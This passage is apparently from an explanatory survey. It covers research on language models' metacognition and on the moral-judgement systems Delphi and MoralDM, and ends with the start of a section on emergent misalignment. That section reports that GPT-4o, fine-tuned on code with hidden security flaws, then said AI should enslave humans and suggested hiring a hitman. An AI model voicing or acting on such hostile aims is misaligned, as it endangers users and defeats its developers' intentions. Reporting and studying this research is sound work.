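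It is also unclear how similar the underlying processes are in people and models. Steyvers and Peters mention a theory that people feel sure of an answer when most of the candidates that come to mind agree. Researchers can measure a model's confidence similarly, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, but the model does not do this counting itself. Steyvers and Peters think that people usually separately evaluate their own first judgement, and that models may not do so unless a prompt requires it.

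### Delegating a question

Language models learn from many passages in which people say they are unsure, so they may express doubt about a question that merely sounds hard. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to avoid this problem with two games inspired by research on animals, which cannot report their confidence in words.

In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a teammate did on some earlier questions. It can then answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he knew which ones it could answer. A model that can judge its own knowledge should answer those and pass the rest to the teammate.

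Ackerman used statistical controls to remove the effect of visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic or length. After that, the relationship between a model having been right before and choosing to answer was weak. The correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, although newer models tended to do better. For models whose probabilities for each option were available, the correlation between a model's earlier uncertainty and whether it chose to answer came close to 0.5 in the best case. The models were therefore using some internal signal, though it was a mediocre guide to whether they were right.

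The signal rarely helped the team much. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most teams did substantially worse than their better player. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Several delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. On the questions they kept, models gave a different answer from their first one nearly 30 per cent of the time, so the knowledge they were supposed to be judging changed with the wording of the prompt.

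In the Second Chance Game, the model learns that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing what that answer was, and must choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Because models sometimes change their answers for no reason, Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt said only that the earlier response had got lost. The score compares the two:

score = (change rate when "wrong" − change rate when "lost") ÷ (1 − change rate when "lost")

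If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers in the control and 60 per cent in the game, it scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The best models scored about the same. Ackerman checked whether they were choosing at random, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. None of these explanations fitted OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-4o Mini on either of the two question sets he analysed this way.

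Oddly, though, the models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. A model that was sure of its first answer should find that answer easy to predict and avoid. Ackerman takes this pattern as a sign that the models predict themselves differently from people. That is plausible, but no people played the game for comparison.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested more recent models on 524 questions across six tasks, from learning invented words to understanding irony. In five of the tasks, the model gives an answer, then indicates whether to keep or withdraw it and whether it would bet on being right. The main measure is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. In the ten-answer example, a system that withdrew only its three errors would score +100 points, while a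 system that kept or withdrew everything would score 0.

The 20 models varied widely. Five of them, including four of Google's Gemini models, generally kept at least 95 per cent of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91 and 99 per cent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. The difference was 39.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.9 for GPT-5.4.

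The exact ranking means little, because strong models make few errors and each model was asked each question only once. Sonnet's best result was +93.0 points, on a task about comparing magnitudes. Its accuracy there implies that it got only two of the 88 questions wrong, so it must have withdrawn both wrong answers and a few right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, its average over the five tasks would have been ten points lower and it would have lost first place.

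Cacioli's rankings of models for accuracy and for self-monitoring appear nearly unrelated. He describes them as largely inverted, but the correlation he reports between them is 0.16. Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested 12 leading models and 460 people on their *MetaLoop* benchmark, and likewise found that accuracy does not predict metacognition and that highly accurate models routinely approve their own errors. Size does not reliably predict self-monitoring either. On the battery's calibration task, larger Qwen models were worse at withdrawing their errors selectively, larger versions of GPT-5.4 were better, and size made almost no difference to Google's Gemma models.

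Some of the most worrying results come from the induction task, which uses invented words. In a typical question, a "fep" is star-shaped, yellow and bumpy, and the model has to decide which is more likely to be another fep: an orange, fuzzy star or a yellow, bumpy circle. Cacioli designed six of the questions to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept all six answers and bet on every one.

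These models may have been like a number-game learner whose list of candidate rules leaves out the true one, though six questions are too few to be sure. If the same inductive bias produces both a model's answer and its confidence in that answer, the confidence will not reveal that the bias is at fault.

The sixth task tests whether a model plans ahead. The model first chooses whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But with these payoffs, answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so Sonnet may have been right to ask for so few hints. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on this task, while Haiku, which asked for hints more often, scored 0.80.

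### Questions without a right option

In medicine, it is sometimes right to decline to answer a question. Griot and colleagues (2025) built a multiple-choice medical test that included invented concepts, malformed questions and altered answer options, and checked whether language models could detect them. They concluded that the models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning.

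*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) objects that this conclusion treats several abilities as one. A model might be good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones by confidence but bad at noticing that the right answer is missing from the list. Recognising that nobody could know the answer and declining to answer are also separate abilities. To distinguish them, the preprint reanalyses 1,373 of the questions with two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the much newer GPT-5.5.

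The objection seems fair. A model could recognise an invented disease and still choose an option because the format requires one, and a different instruction might fix that. But the distinction doesn't help a patient who acts on the answer. Radiology has the same problem. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on a test of whether models can recognise when to leave a diagnosis to a person. Many gave wrong findings with full confidence.

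### What rechecking has changed

Another old complaint, that models cannot correct their own reasoning, is still partly true of small models. Liu and colleagues cite work by Advani in which small models fixed some of their errors when they reflected on an answer, but often introduced new ones.

Reasoning models often go back over a step, criticise it and try something else before giving a final answer. These habits go along with higher accuracy, so it is no longer generally true that models cannot correct themselves. There is less evidence that reasoning models can identify which of their final answers are wrong. Barkan and colleagues found them no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning improved answers but made self-assessment worse, although they tested this only on problems that involve manipulating digits.

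Two versions of a Qwen model in Cacioli's battery are the same size, but only one does extended reasoning. The reasoning version ranked fourth for accuracy and the ordinary one twelfth. Yet the ordinary version withdrew its wrong answers 29.5 points more often than its right ones, while the difference for the reasoning version was only 1.5 points.

We should expect successful checking to reduce a system's discrimination somewhat. If the second system in the ten-answer example were 90 per cent sure of one of its three errors and 60 per cent sure of the other two, its discrimination would be about 0.83. If it then rechecked the two doubtful answers, corrected both and became 90 per cent sure of them, it would have nine right answers instead of seven. But it would be equally sure of all ten, so its discrimination would fall to 0.5. The user would have fewer errors to worry about but couldn't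 use the system's confidence to find the remaining one. Another check of the same kind would miss it too, because the system never doubted that answer.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues report that a model's reflective passages often barely change its confidence and sometimes reinforce an error. A statement in the model's output that it will double-check a step is therefore weak evidence that the step was actually tested.

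### When does a report depend on what is going on inside?

When Claude Opus 4.1 played the Delegate Game without being told to reply with a single letter, it gave unprompted reasons for its choices. Ackerman found that these reasons often contradicted each other between replies, and even within a reply. The reasons do not seem to have guided the choices.

People, too, sometimes explain a choice with reasons they made up afterwards, and they may sincerely believe those reasons. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence of introspection in both people and models. A better test for a model is to change something inside it and see whether its report also changes.

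In 2025, Jack Lindsey applied this idea by injecting a concept into a model's internal activity and testing whether the model could detect it. The method resembles the patching experiments on letter and word patterns, but this one tests what the model reports about itself. Because Lindsey injected the concept, he knew what a true report would be. According to Liu and colleagues, models can sometimes identify an injected concept, but the ability is fragile.

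Li and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a score calculated from their brain activity and try to change it. They gave language models examples paired with scores for the models' own internal activity, then tested whether the models could report or shift that activity. Models with about eight billion weights often did better than chance, as did models with 70 billion. The models did better when they had more examples and when the activity had a clear meaning in words, but they could monitor only a small part of their internal activity. Related work by Yalon and colleagues adds causal evidence.

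Other researchers have asked whether a model has better access to itself than an outsider does. Steyvers and Peters cite a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues which suggests that models predict their own behaviour better than they predict another model's. Ackerman points out that the models needed fine-tuning to do this. Song and colleagues, who studied models' knowledge of language, found no sign of such an advantage.

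Cash and Oppenheimer studied whether models can explain how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 could do this about as well as people can, while the older GPT-4o could not. This is a modest standard, since people's explanations can be unreliable, but the result is evidence against the view that a model's account of its own decisions is always made up.

These experiments suggest that a model's report is most likely to depend on an internal state when the state has a name, affects much of the model's activity and is the subject of the question. An explanation that a model volunteers afterwards does not reliably meet any of these conditions.

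### Which complaint survives, and what about moral questions?

Many language models have some information about which of their answers are wrong, and a few act on it, so it is false to say that language models in general have no metacognition. But they don't flag their errors dependably. Whether a model flags an error varies with the task, the wording, the company that trained it and how it had to express its doubt, and a high accuracy score doesn't help predict it. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, which seems about right for the models researchers have tested. Most of those are a year or more behind the best models of October 2026, so the particular scores may be out of date.

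None of the main experiments here used moral questions. Ackerman's questions were about facts and science, and Griot and colleagues' were medical. Cacioli's battery includes a task on social understanding, but it covers topics like irony and false beliefs rather than right and wrong. We cannot assume that the results carry over to moral questions, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from +8.3 to +93.0 points between tasks within a single battery.

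Moral questions are also hard to test in this way, because measuring calibration and discrimination requires an answer key. Easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, have agreed answers, but a good model will make almost no errors on them, which leaves too little to measure. Disputed questions have no agreed answers. A researcher could use majority opinion as the key, but that would measure how well the model's confidence predicts agreement with most people. This is useful to know, but it is different from how well the model's confidence predicts whether it is right.

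Some tests can reveal overconfidence without anyone knowing the right answer. Liu and colleagues describe work by Prasad and Nguyen in which language models debated each other and rated their chances of winning. Only one side could win, yet both were often highly confident, so at least one had to be overconfident. Their confidence also tended to grow as the debate went on. One could run the same test on a moral dispute by having a model argue each side in turn. If it ended up nearly certain both times, its confidence would be no evidence that either side was right. A model that passed the test might still be wrong, because a judge with a consistent prejudice would pass too.

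## Two machines built to judge right and wrong from past cases: Delphi and MoralDM

The teams behind Delphi and MoralDM marked their systems' answers in much the same way, counting an answer as correct if it agreed with most of the people they had asked. The systems otherwise have little in common. Delphi is a neural network trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements, so it is a test of moral induction. MoralDM stores a few solved dilemmas as sets of relations and judges a new dilemma by matching it to them, so it is a test of moral analogy.

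### What Delphi learned from

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online in October 2021. Anyone could type in an action and get a short verdict. "Helping a friend" got "it's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" got "it's bad". The system attracted far more interest than its developers expected. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries from the public.

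Delphi's developers compiled its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing datasets. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes four main sources.

| Source | Judgements | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
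| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, marked for offensive or prejudiced content |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with clear-cut answers |

People made fewer separate judgements than these numbers suggest, because the developers created extra items by rewriting existing ones. For example, they changed the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind". About 478,000 of the items are statements of this sort, which Delphi has to accept or reject.

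The judgements also came from a narrow group of people, whom Jiang and colleagues describe as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Talat, Blix and colleagues add in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the two largest sources draw heavily on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

Delphi's developers started with a version of T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, that had already been given extra training on common-sense questions. Moral verdicts often depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, you can't judge whether it's acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin unless you know what would happen. The developers then fine-tuned this model on the Norm Bank for about three days. For each situation, Delphi learned to produce a label (good, bad or up to the individual)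 and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

### Accuracy and altered cases

Delphi's answers agreed with crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time on situations that the developers had held back from training. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent on the same test, GPT-3.5 79.4 and GPT-4 79.5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a language model to predict people's moral judgements, and that developers need to teach it those judgements explicitly.

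The comparison favours Delphi in two ways. The test situations come from the same datasets as the training situations, so they were new to Delphi but of a familiar kind. The general models also had to answer without seeing examples of the kind of verdict the researchers wanted. When GPT-3 was given some examples in its prompt, its score rose to 82.8 per cent, so more than half of its shortfall seems to have come from not having been shown what kind of answer to give.

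Delphi needed few examples to do fairly well. With 0.1 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements, it reached 86.9 per cent, and the other 99.9 per cent of the data added only about six points. Perhaps the underlying model had already learned most of the relevant distinctions from ordinary text, or perhaps most of the test questions are easy. The variety of the examples also mattered. A model trained on a mixture of simple actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") scored 89.7 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for one trained on seven times as many simple actions.

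The most interesting results are those in which changing the details of a case changes Delphi's answer. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It labels mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. A network that had learnt only to react to words such as "killing" would get some of these cases wrong, so the results help to rule out the simplest shortcuts as an explanation for Delphi's answers.

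The researchers wrote 259 such situations and compared Delphi's answers with people's. Whenever an added detail made people's verdicts harsher or milder, Delphi's verdicts moved in the same direction, and 74.5 per cent of the time they moved by the same amount. Delphi's accuracy was 16.1 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. These results are decent evidence that Delphi had learnt something about how circumstances change a verdict, at least for the sorts of circumstances its developers thought of.

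### What the public found

Visitors to the website tried other questions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors could also fairly easily get racist or sexist verdicts from it, or approval of genocide. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything.

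Some of Delphi's errors were merely odd. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi judged becoming a robot to be bad but becoming a cyborg to be acceptable. Other errors would matter in practice. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the developers acknowledged that Delphi had trouble with acts that may be illegal, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Delphi also called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive, although it did distinguish between greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and doing so in Vietnam.

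To measure prejudice more systematically, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, making 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but with about 6 per cent of those about rich, poor and other economic groups. It made no errors about gender or sexual orientation.

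When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. So some of the original errors may be due to ambiguity, since "poor people have the right to own property" can also be read as a claim about how poor people are actually treated. The remaining errors, about homeless people and North Koreans for example, are harder to explain this way.

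The developers then collected new judgements on about 78,000 queries from the public, many of them about gender, race or religion, and trained an improved version, Delphi+. It disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the original statements and 0.1 per cent of the "should" statements. The improvement depended on members of the public having already asked awkward questions.

### Is a prediction of opinion a verdict?

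Talat and colleagues object to the whole enterprise, so better data would not have satisfied them. Delphi's developers had called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people judge to be right and wrong, whether or not those judgements are correct. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that answers "it's wrong" makes a moral judgement, and that moral judgements tell people how to act.

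A small calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people call an act acceptable and 40 call it wrong. If a model gives "acceptable" the probability *p*, its average loss on these judgements is

−0.6 × log *p* − 0.4 × log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so a well-trained model will learn the actual split of opinion. A survey would report that split, but Delphi gives only the verdict "it's okay" and leaves out the 40 people who disagreed. Talat and colleagues point out that disagreement is to be expected in a description of people's opinions, but that a single code of conduct cannot contain contradictory instructions. The variety of opinion that the developers present as a strength of their data is therefore a problem for a system that must give one answer.

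Talat and colleagues also deny that the most common moral opinion is likely to be right. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton found that the average of many guesses about the weight of an ox was very close to its true weight. But an ox has a weight that one can check on a scale, and guesses that are too high tend to cancel out guesses that are too low. They consider it a category error to treat morality in the same way. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A model that learnt from a representative sample there would learn the prejudice, and this would make it more accurate at predicting local opinion.

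They argue that ethics depends on people being able to challenge the accepted opinion, which is often how moral views have changed. They describe a model like Delphi as populism without democracy, because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to object. It also leaves nobody to hold responsible. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgements, but they don't know what verdicts a model will produce from them, and nobody in particular holds the resulting opinion.

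*Do androids dream of being good people?* makes a similar objection to machines that imitate majority behaviour. It adds that these machines still rely on a moral theory, because whoever decides which behaviour counts as appropriate is already using one.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts the judgements of particular participants, which the researchers do not necessarily endorse, and that it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They chose to learn from examples partly to limit the influence of their own values, since researchers who write down principles have to decide which ones to consider. They also argue that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, so leaving ethics out of them is not a neutral choice. Talat and colleagues had also complained that the project represented almost only computer scientists. Later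 versions of the paper include a philosopher, Regina Rini, as a co-author.

The reply works well for the Norm Bank, which records what some people judged, but less well for Delphi's answers. In the human rights test, the developers counted disagreement with the Universal Declaration as an error without asking what the crowdworkers thought, so their standard of right and wrong did not come from the data. They also used Delphi to choose more moral sentences for stories and, after further training, to detect hate speech. In both uses, its predictions serve as verdicts. Delphi's answers would have been easier to regard as descriptions if they had included how opinion was split and who had been asked.

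### Morals, manners and milk

Delphi answers "it's bad" to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy". Talat and colleagues object that this is medical advice and that drinking soy milk wrongs nobody. Delphi also gives a negative judgement of Mormons drinking coffee, which their religion forbids. Jiang and colleagues defend the broad scope of their data by citing recent work by moral psychologists who deny any coherent distinction between moral and merely conventional rules.

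Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, thinks the distinction between moral rules and conventions is essential. He cites research in which even young children tended to say that hitting someone would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but that a rule about clothing depends on the people in charge. A system that learns only from other people's verdicts has no basis for treating the two kinds of rule differently. Olson argues that if such a system reaches true moral beliefs, it does so by luck, because it would have learnt the opposite just as readily from different data. As a warning, he cites Tay, a chatbot that learnt from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Microsoft had to withdraw it within a day because it repeated their abuse.

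Olson proposes testing a system by training it on ordinary verdicts, then training it again on the same situations with the verdicts reversed. A good system should change its verdicts about conventions but still judge that killing is wrong. Olson expects any system that learns purely from examples to fail. That seems likely for Delphi, given how training works, but he reports no results.

He proposes giving such systems basic moral principles that training cannot override. He admits the obvious objection that these principles would also rest on somebody's say-so, that of the programmers. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on a particular society's outlook. That may be true, but abstract principles also settle fewer cases. For instance, "do not harm others" does not determine whether reading a child's messages is harmful.

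### Adding principles to Delphi

Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, accept that a system which learns only from examples will reproduce the prejudices of the people who supplied those examples. They take their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements about cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should also correct those judgements, a method called reflective equilibrium. The developers acknowledge that Delphi covers only the part of this method that learns from people's judgements.

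They tried to add some of the other side in an experimental version, Delphi-Hybrid. It judges a situation in four steps:

1. It breaks the description into parts and produces some paraphrases.
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each of these, and also applies ten fixed moral rules, such as "do not kill", which come from the philosopher Bernard Gert.
3. It marks every pair of verdicts that contradict each other.
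4. It looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions.

The hybrid's final answer on "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" is negative, because Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide" and the result of the rule against killing are both negative, even though Delphi's verdict on "achieve a greater good" alone is positive. The hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi alone on provocative queries of this kind from the public website, but 2.0 per cent less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank situations.

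This procedure is a simple form of self-checking, because it compares a verdict with principles and with verdicts on related cases. It would probably catch some of the errors Delphi makes when a pleasant phrase is attached to a terrible act. But the principles are ten fixed rules, which can correct judgements about cases but can't be revised in light of them.

### MoralDM: a dilemma as a set of relations

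MoralDM is older than Delphi and much smaller. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, built it to reproduce an effect that psychologists had found. In one of their cases, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. If you send it to a second, larger camp, you will save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp will die. Most people choose not to divert the convoy, although doing so would save more lives.

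Before MoralDM can judge a dilemma, a language program translates it into logical statements about who does what to whom and what causes what. The language program works only with simplified English and needs some help from a person. Dehghani and colleagues chose this method because it is faster than writing the statements by hand, and because researchers who write them by hand can easily choose a description that makes their program succeed, even without meaning to.

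Two parts of MoralDM then work on the case at the same time. The first uses fixed rules to check whether an option violates a "sacred value", something that people refuse to trade for other benefits, such as a human life. If no sacred value is involved, the program chooses the option with the best consequences. If one is, the program gives less weight to the numbers and tends to choose doing nothing. In the famine case it leaves the convoy alone, as most people do.

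The second part compares the new dilemma with every solved one in memory, using the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that implements Gentner's theory of analogy. One stored case concerns money for preventing traffic accidents. The money saves 50 lives a year in one area and could save 200 in another, and the earlier decision was to leave it where it was. The match suggests letting the convoy continue to its current destination, even though one case is about food deliveries and the other is about road safety.

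If several stored cases match well enough, the program chooses the decision that the largest number of them support. If the rules and the analogies disagree, it follows the rules, so in this first version analogy mainly helps with cases that the rules do not cover.

### Working through a match

Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, gave analogy a larger role. In their version, rules supply some facts about the dilemma, but the verdict comes from a matching case. They used dilemmas in which people's judgements depend on a subtle difference. For example, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one dilemma, you could save them by throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, you could save them by throwing a guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest. People generally accept the first action and reject the second.

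The numbers of people killed and saved are the same in both versions. One explanation for the different judgements is the principle of double effect, which permits causing harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids using the harm as the means. The death of the guest on the patio is a side effect of saving the others, while the guest on the bomb saves them by dying. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that later experiments have cast doubt on this principle, but it fits the judgements they wanted to reproduce.

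As an example of the matching, the patio case can serve as the solved case and a standard trolley dilemma as the new one. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill one.

| Solved case: the patio | New case: the trolley |
|---|---|
| Throwing the bomb would kill one guest | Switching the trolley would kill one worker |
| Doing nothing would let nine guests die | Doing nothing would let five workers die |
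| You would be directly responsible for throwing it | You would be directly responsible for switching it |
| Throwing it prevents the nine deaths | Switching it prevents the five deaths |
| The one death is not the means of preventing them | The one death is not the means of preventing them |
| You decide to throw the bomb | (no decision yet) |

The Structure-Mapping Engine first lines up statements that contain the same relation, such as "prevents". Things that fill the same places in those relations then correspond, so the bomb corresponds to the trolley and the patio to the side track. The engine ranks matches higher when their relations are connected to each other. A statement in the solved case connects the first five facts by saying that together they make throwing the bomb the right choice.

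The last row has no counterpart in the new case. The engine creates one by putting the corresponding things from the new case into the unmatched statement, which gives the candidate inference "you decide to switch the trolley". Before accepting it, the program checks whether anything the match implies is already known to be false in the new case. Nothing is, so the verdict is to switch the trolley.

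Suppose the new case is the one in which you could throw a guest onto the bomb. It resembles the patio case far more than the trolley case does, since it has the same restaurant, bomb and nine guests. The candidate inference would be to throw the guest. But the match also implies that the one death is not the means of saving the others, and in this case it is, so the program rejects the match and tries the next one.

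### Stored cases or generalisations?

Comparing a dilemma with every case in memory takes too long if the memory is large, and people don't seem to do it. Blass and Forbus therefore used a quicker method that first selects up to three cases by a rough measure of overlap, then runs the full matching only on those. But rough overlap favours surface features, so the method may retrieve one bomb case when given the other.

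To remedy this, they used induction to support analogy, by having the program merge similar cases into generalisations. When it merges the patio and trolley cases, it replaces the bomb and the trolley with an abstract "thing" and records how often each fact occurs. "The one death is not the means" occurs in both cases and gets a probability of 1, while "there is a bomb" gets one half. If a third case without a bomb is added, the bomb's probability falls to one third. The program ignores facts below a set threshold when matching, so surface details drop out as the generalisation takes in more cases.

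The experiment used eight dilemmas in four pairs. In each pair, the harm was a side effect in one version and a means in the other. Blass and Forbus left out their other dilemmas because the right answer to those was always to do nothing, so a program could have scored well by never acting. They tested the program on each dilemma with every possible selection of the other seven as its memory. A full memory of seven contained three cases with the same structure as the new one and four with the opposite structure.

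Matching against generalisations alone did exactly as well as the exhaustive search through all the cases, which Blass and Forbus treated as the best possible result. Every method improved as the memory grew, somewhat more steadily with generalisations (a correlation of 0.40) than with the stored cases alone (0.32). The overall difference between the methods was only marginally significant, but it depended significantly on the size of the memory. In *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence*, Blass (2018) sums up the result by saying that generalisations led to more human-like judgements than separate cases did.

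The experiment used only eight dilemmas. Because of the check for false implications, the program could give either the right answer or none in it, so the scores measure how often it found a usable precedent. The 2008 version got at most 75 per cent of the same dilemmas right.

The results also depended heavily on how each case was described. Before the program matched any cases, rules had already determined whether the harm was a means or a side effect, which is the only fact that separates the two versions of each dilemma. The researchers also edited the cases slightly by hand, for instance to state that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus. A person reading about the restaurant has to notice for herself that the way the guest dies might matter. Blass and Forbus hope that a program could eventually learn such facts from examples too, but they did not test this in the experiment.

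The objection that majority opinion is not morality also applies to MoralDM, since its answers count as correct when they match those most participants gave in the original studies. The objection is weaker here because the researchers were modelling how people decide and did not offer the public a moral adviser. A user who disagrees with a stored verdict could also replace that case. Blass wants users to teach such systems their own ethical views by giving examples.

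### Does judging by similar cases require principles?

Philosophers disagree about how much moral judgement depends on principles. Generalists think it depends on them heavily. Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, think principles matter little, because the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. For example, having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if the promise was made under threat.

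Delphi and MoralDM reach verdicts from earlier cases without a master principle. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, gives reasons to doubt that this supports particularism, as it first seems to. Any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and differ in infinitely many ways. For example, the people in both are not identical to one fish, or to two fish, and so on. So "judge similar cases alike" gives no guidance until something determines which similarities are relevant, much as Goodman showed that "expect more of the same" gives no guidance until something rules out predicates like "grue".

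But this does not mean one needs a complete principle that settles every case. Guarini distinguishes such total standards from contributory ones, which state only that a feature counts for or against an act. "Killing a human counts against an act" is a contributory standard. It can help explain why two cases are similar even if one killing was justified and the other was not. He also thinks one can often deal with exceptions, such as promises made under threat, by adding a few conditions.

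MoralDM fits this description rather well. Nobody gave the 2015 version a rule for deciding its dilemmas, but it compares facts that philosophers already believed to be relevant (whether someone dies, who is responsible, whether the death is a means to an end). The choice of these facts limits how good its analogies can be.

Standards of this kind are harder to find in Delphi. Dancy suggested that neural networks show how one could classify situations without relying on principles, and Guarini trained small networks on moral cases to question this. Whether such networks do without principles depends largely on what one means by a principle. Guarini calls a standard surveyable if it is short enough for a person to think through consciously, and he doubts that a standard that filled even a single volume would qualify. Delphi's 11 billion weights determine a verdict for every situation one can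 type in, so in a sense they are a standard, but not one that anybody could survey. Guarini points out that computers may be able to use such standards perfectly well, but he worries that they are useless when people ask each other for reasons.

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson tried to derive surveyable principles from examples. In *Designing a Moral Machine*, Keats describes a small robot they programmed in 2010 to make sure elderly people take their medicine. It has to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse. Ethicists supplied examples of the right decision, and a learning program derived a general principle from them. The Andersons later built a more general tool, GenEth, which asks an ethicist about a series of cases and works out a principle that fits the answers.

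This approach relies on experts instead of the crowd, so it avoids appealing to the majority but raises the question of which experts to ask. A short principle is also easier to find when there are few considerations to weigh. Guarini notes that an earlier program by the Andersons produced a surveyable principle for medical ethics, but only for a very limited area.

### What one can inspect

GenEth's output is the easiest to examine because it is a learned principle that an ethicist can read and dispute before any machine acts on it. She can also look for a case where the principle gives the wrong answer and add that case to the examples.

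Outsiders can examine Delphi's data and weights. The 2025 article describes the code, the models and the Norm Bank as publicly available, although the project's own page has a form for requesting the data and directs requests for the model to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues. One can search the Norm Bank for situations similar to a new one, but finding some would not show that Delphi's verdict depended on them. The patching experiments on simpler patterns suggest a way to investigate this. Delphi gives no reason for its verdict, so an ordinary user who doubts it can only change the wording and see what happens. Delphi-Hybrid is better in this respect because it shows which partial verdicts and rules conflicted and which it set aside.

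MoralDM can show which earlier case it used, which relations it matched and which inference it drew. Someone who disagrees can object to a particular step, much as people do when they argue about moral analogies. They might say that the earlier case was wrongly decided or that two relations only look alike.

But the record covers only what went into the description. Suppose somebody encodes the case of the colleague's open email account and leaves out that the firm owns the account. The program might match the case to that of the sister's diary and report every step correctly, but the report would not show that a relevant fact was missing.

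## A model trained on insecure code: a narrow lesson with broad moral effects

Delphi's developers trained it on moral verdicts, but fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to moral questions when none of the examples mention right or wrong. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and it began to give hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code.

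They call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with human values or its developers' intentions. In machine learning, "emergent" describes behaviour that appears in large models but not in small ones.

### Six thousand pieces of faulty code

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply. Each reply contained only code, with an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone who uses the computer alter the copy.

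After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new programming requests. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, one of its suggestions was to hire a hitman.

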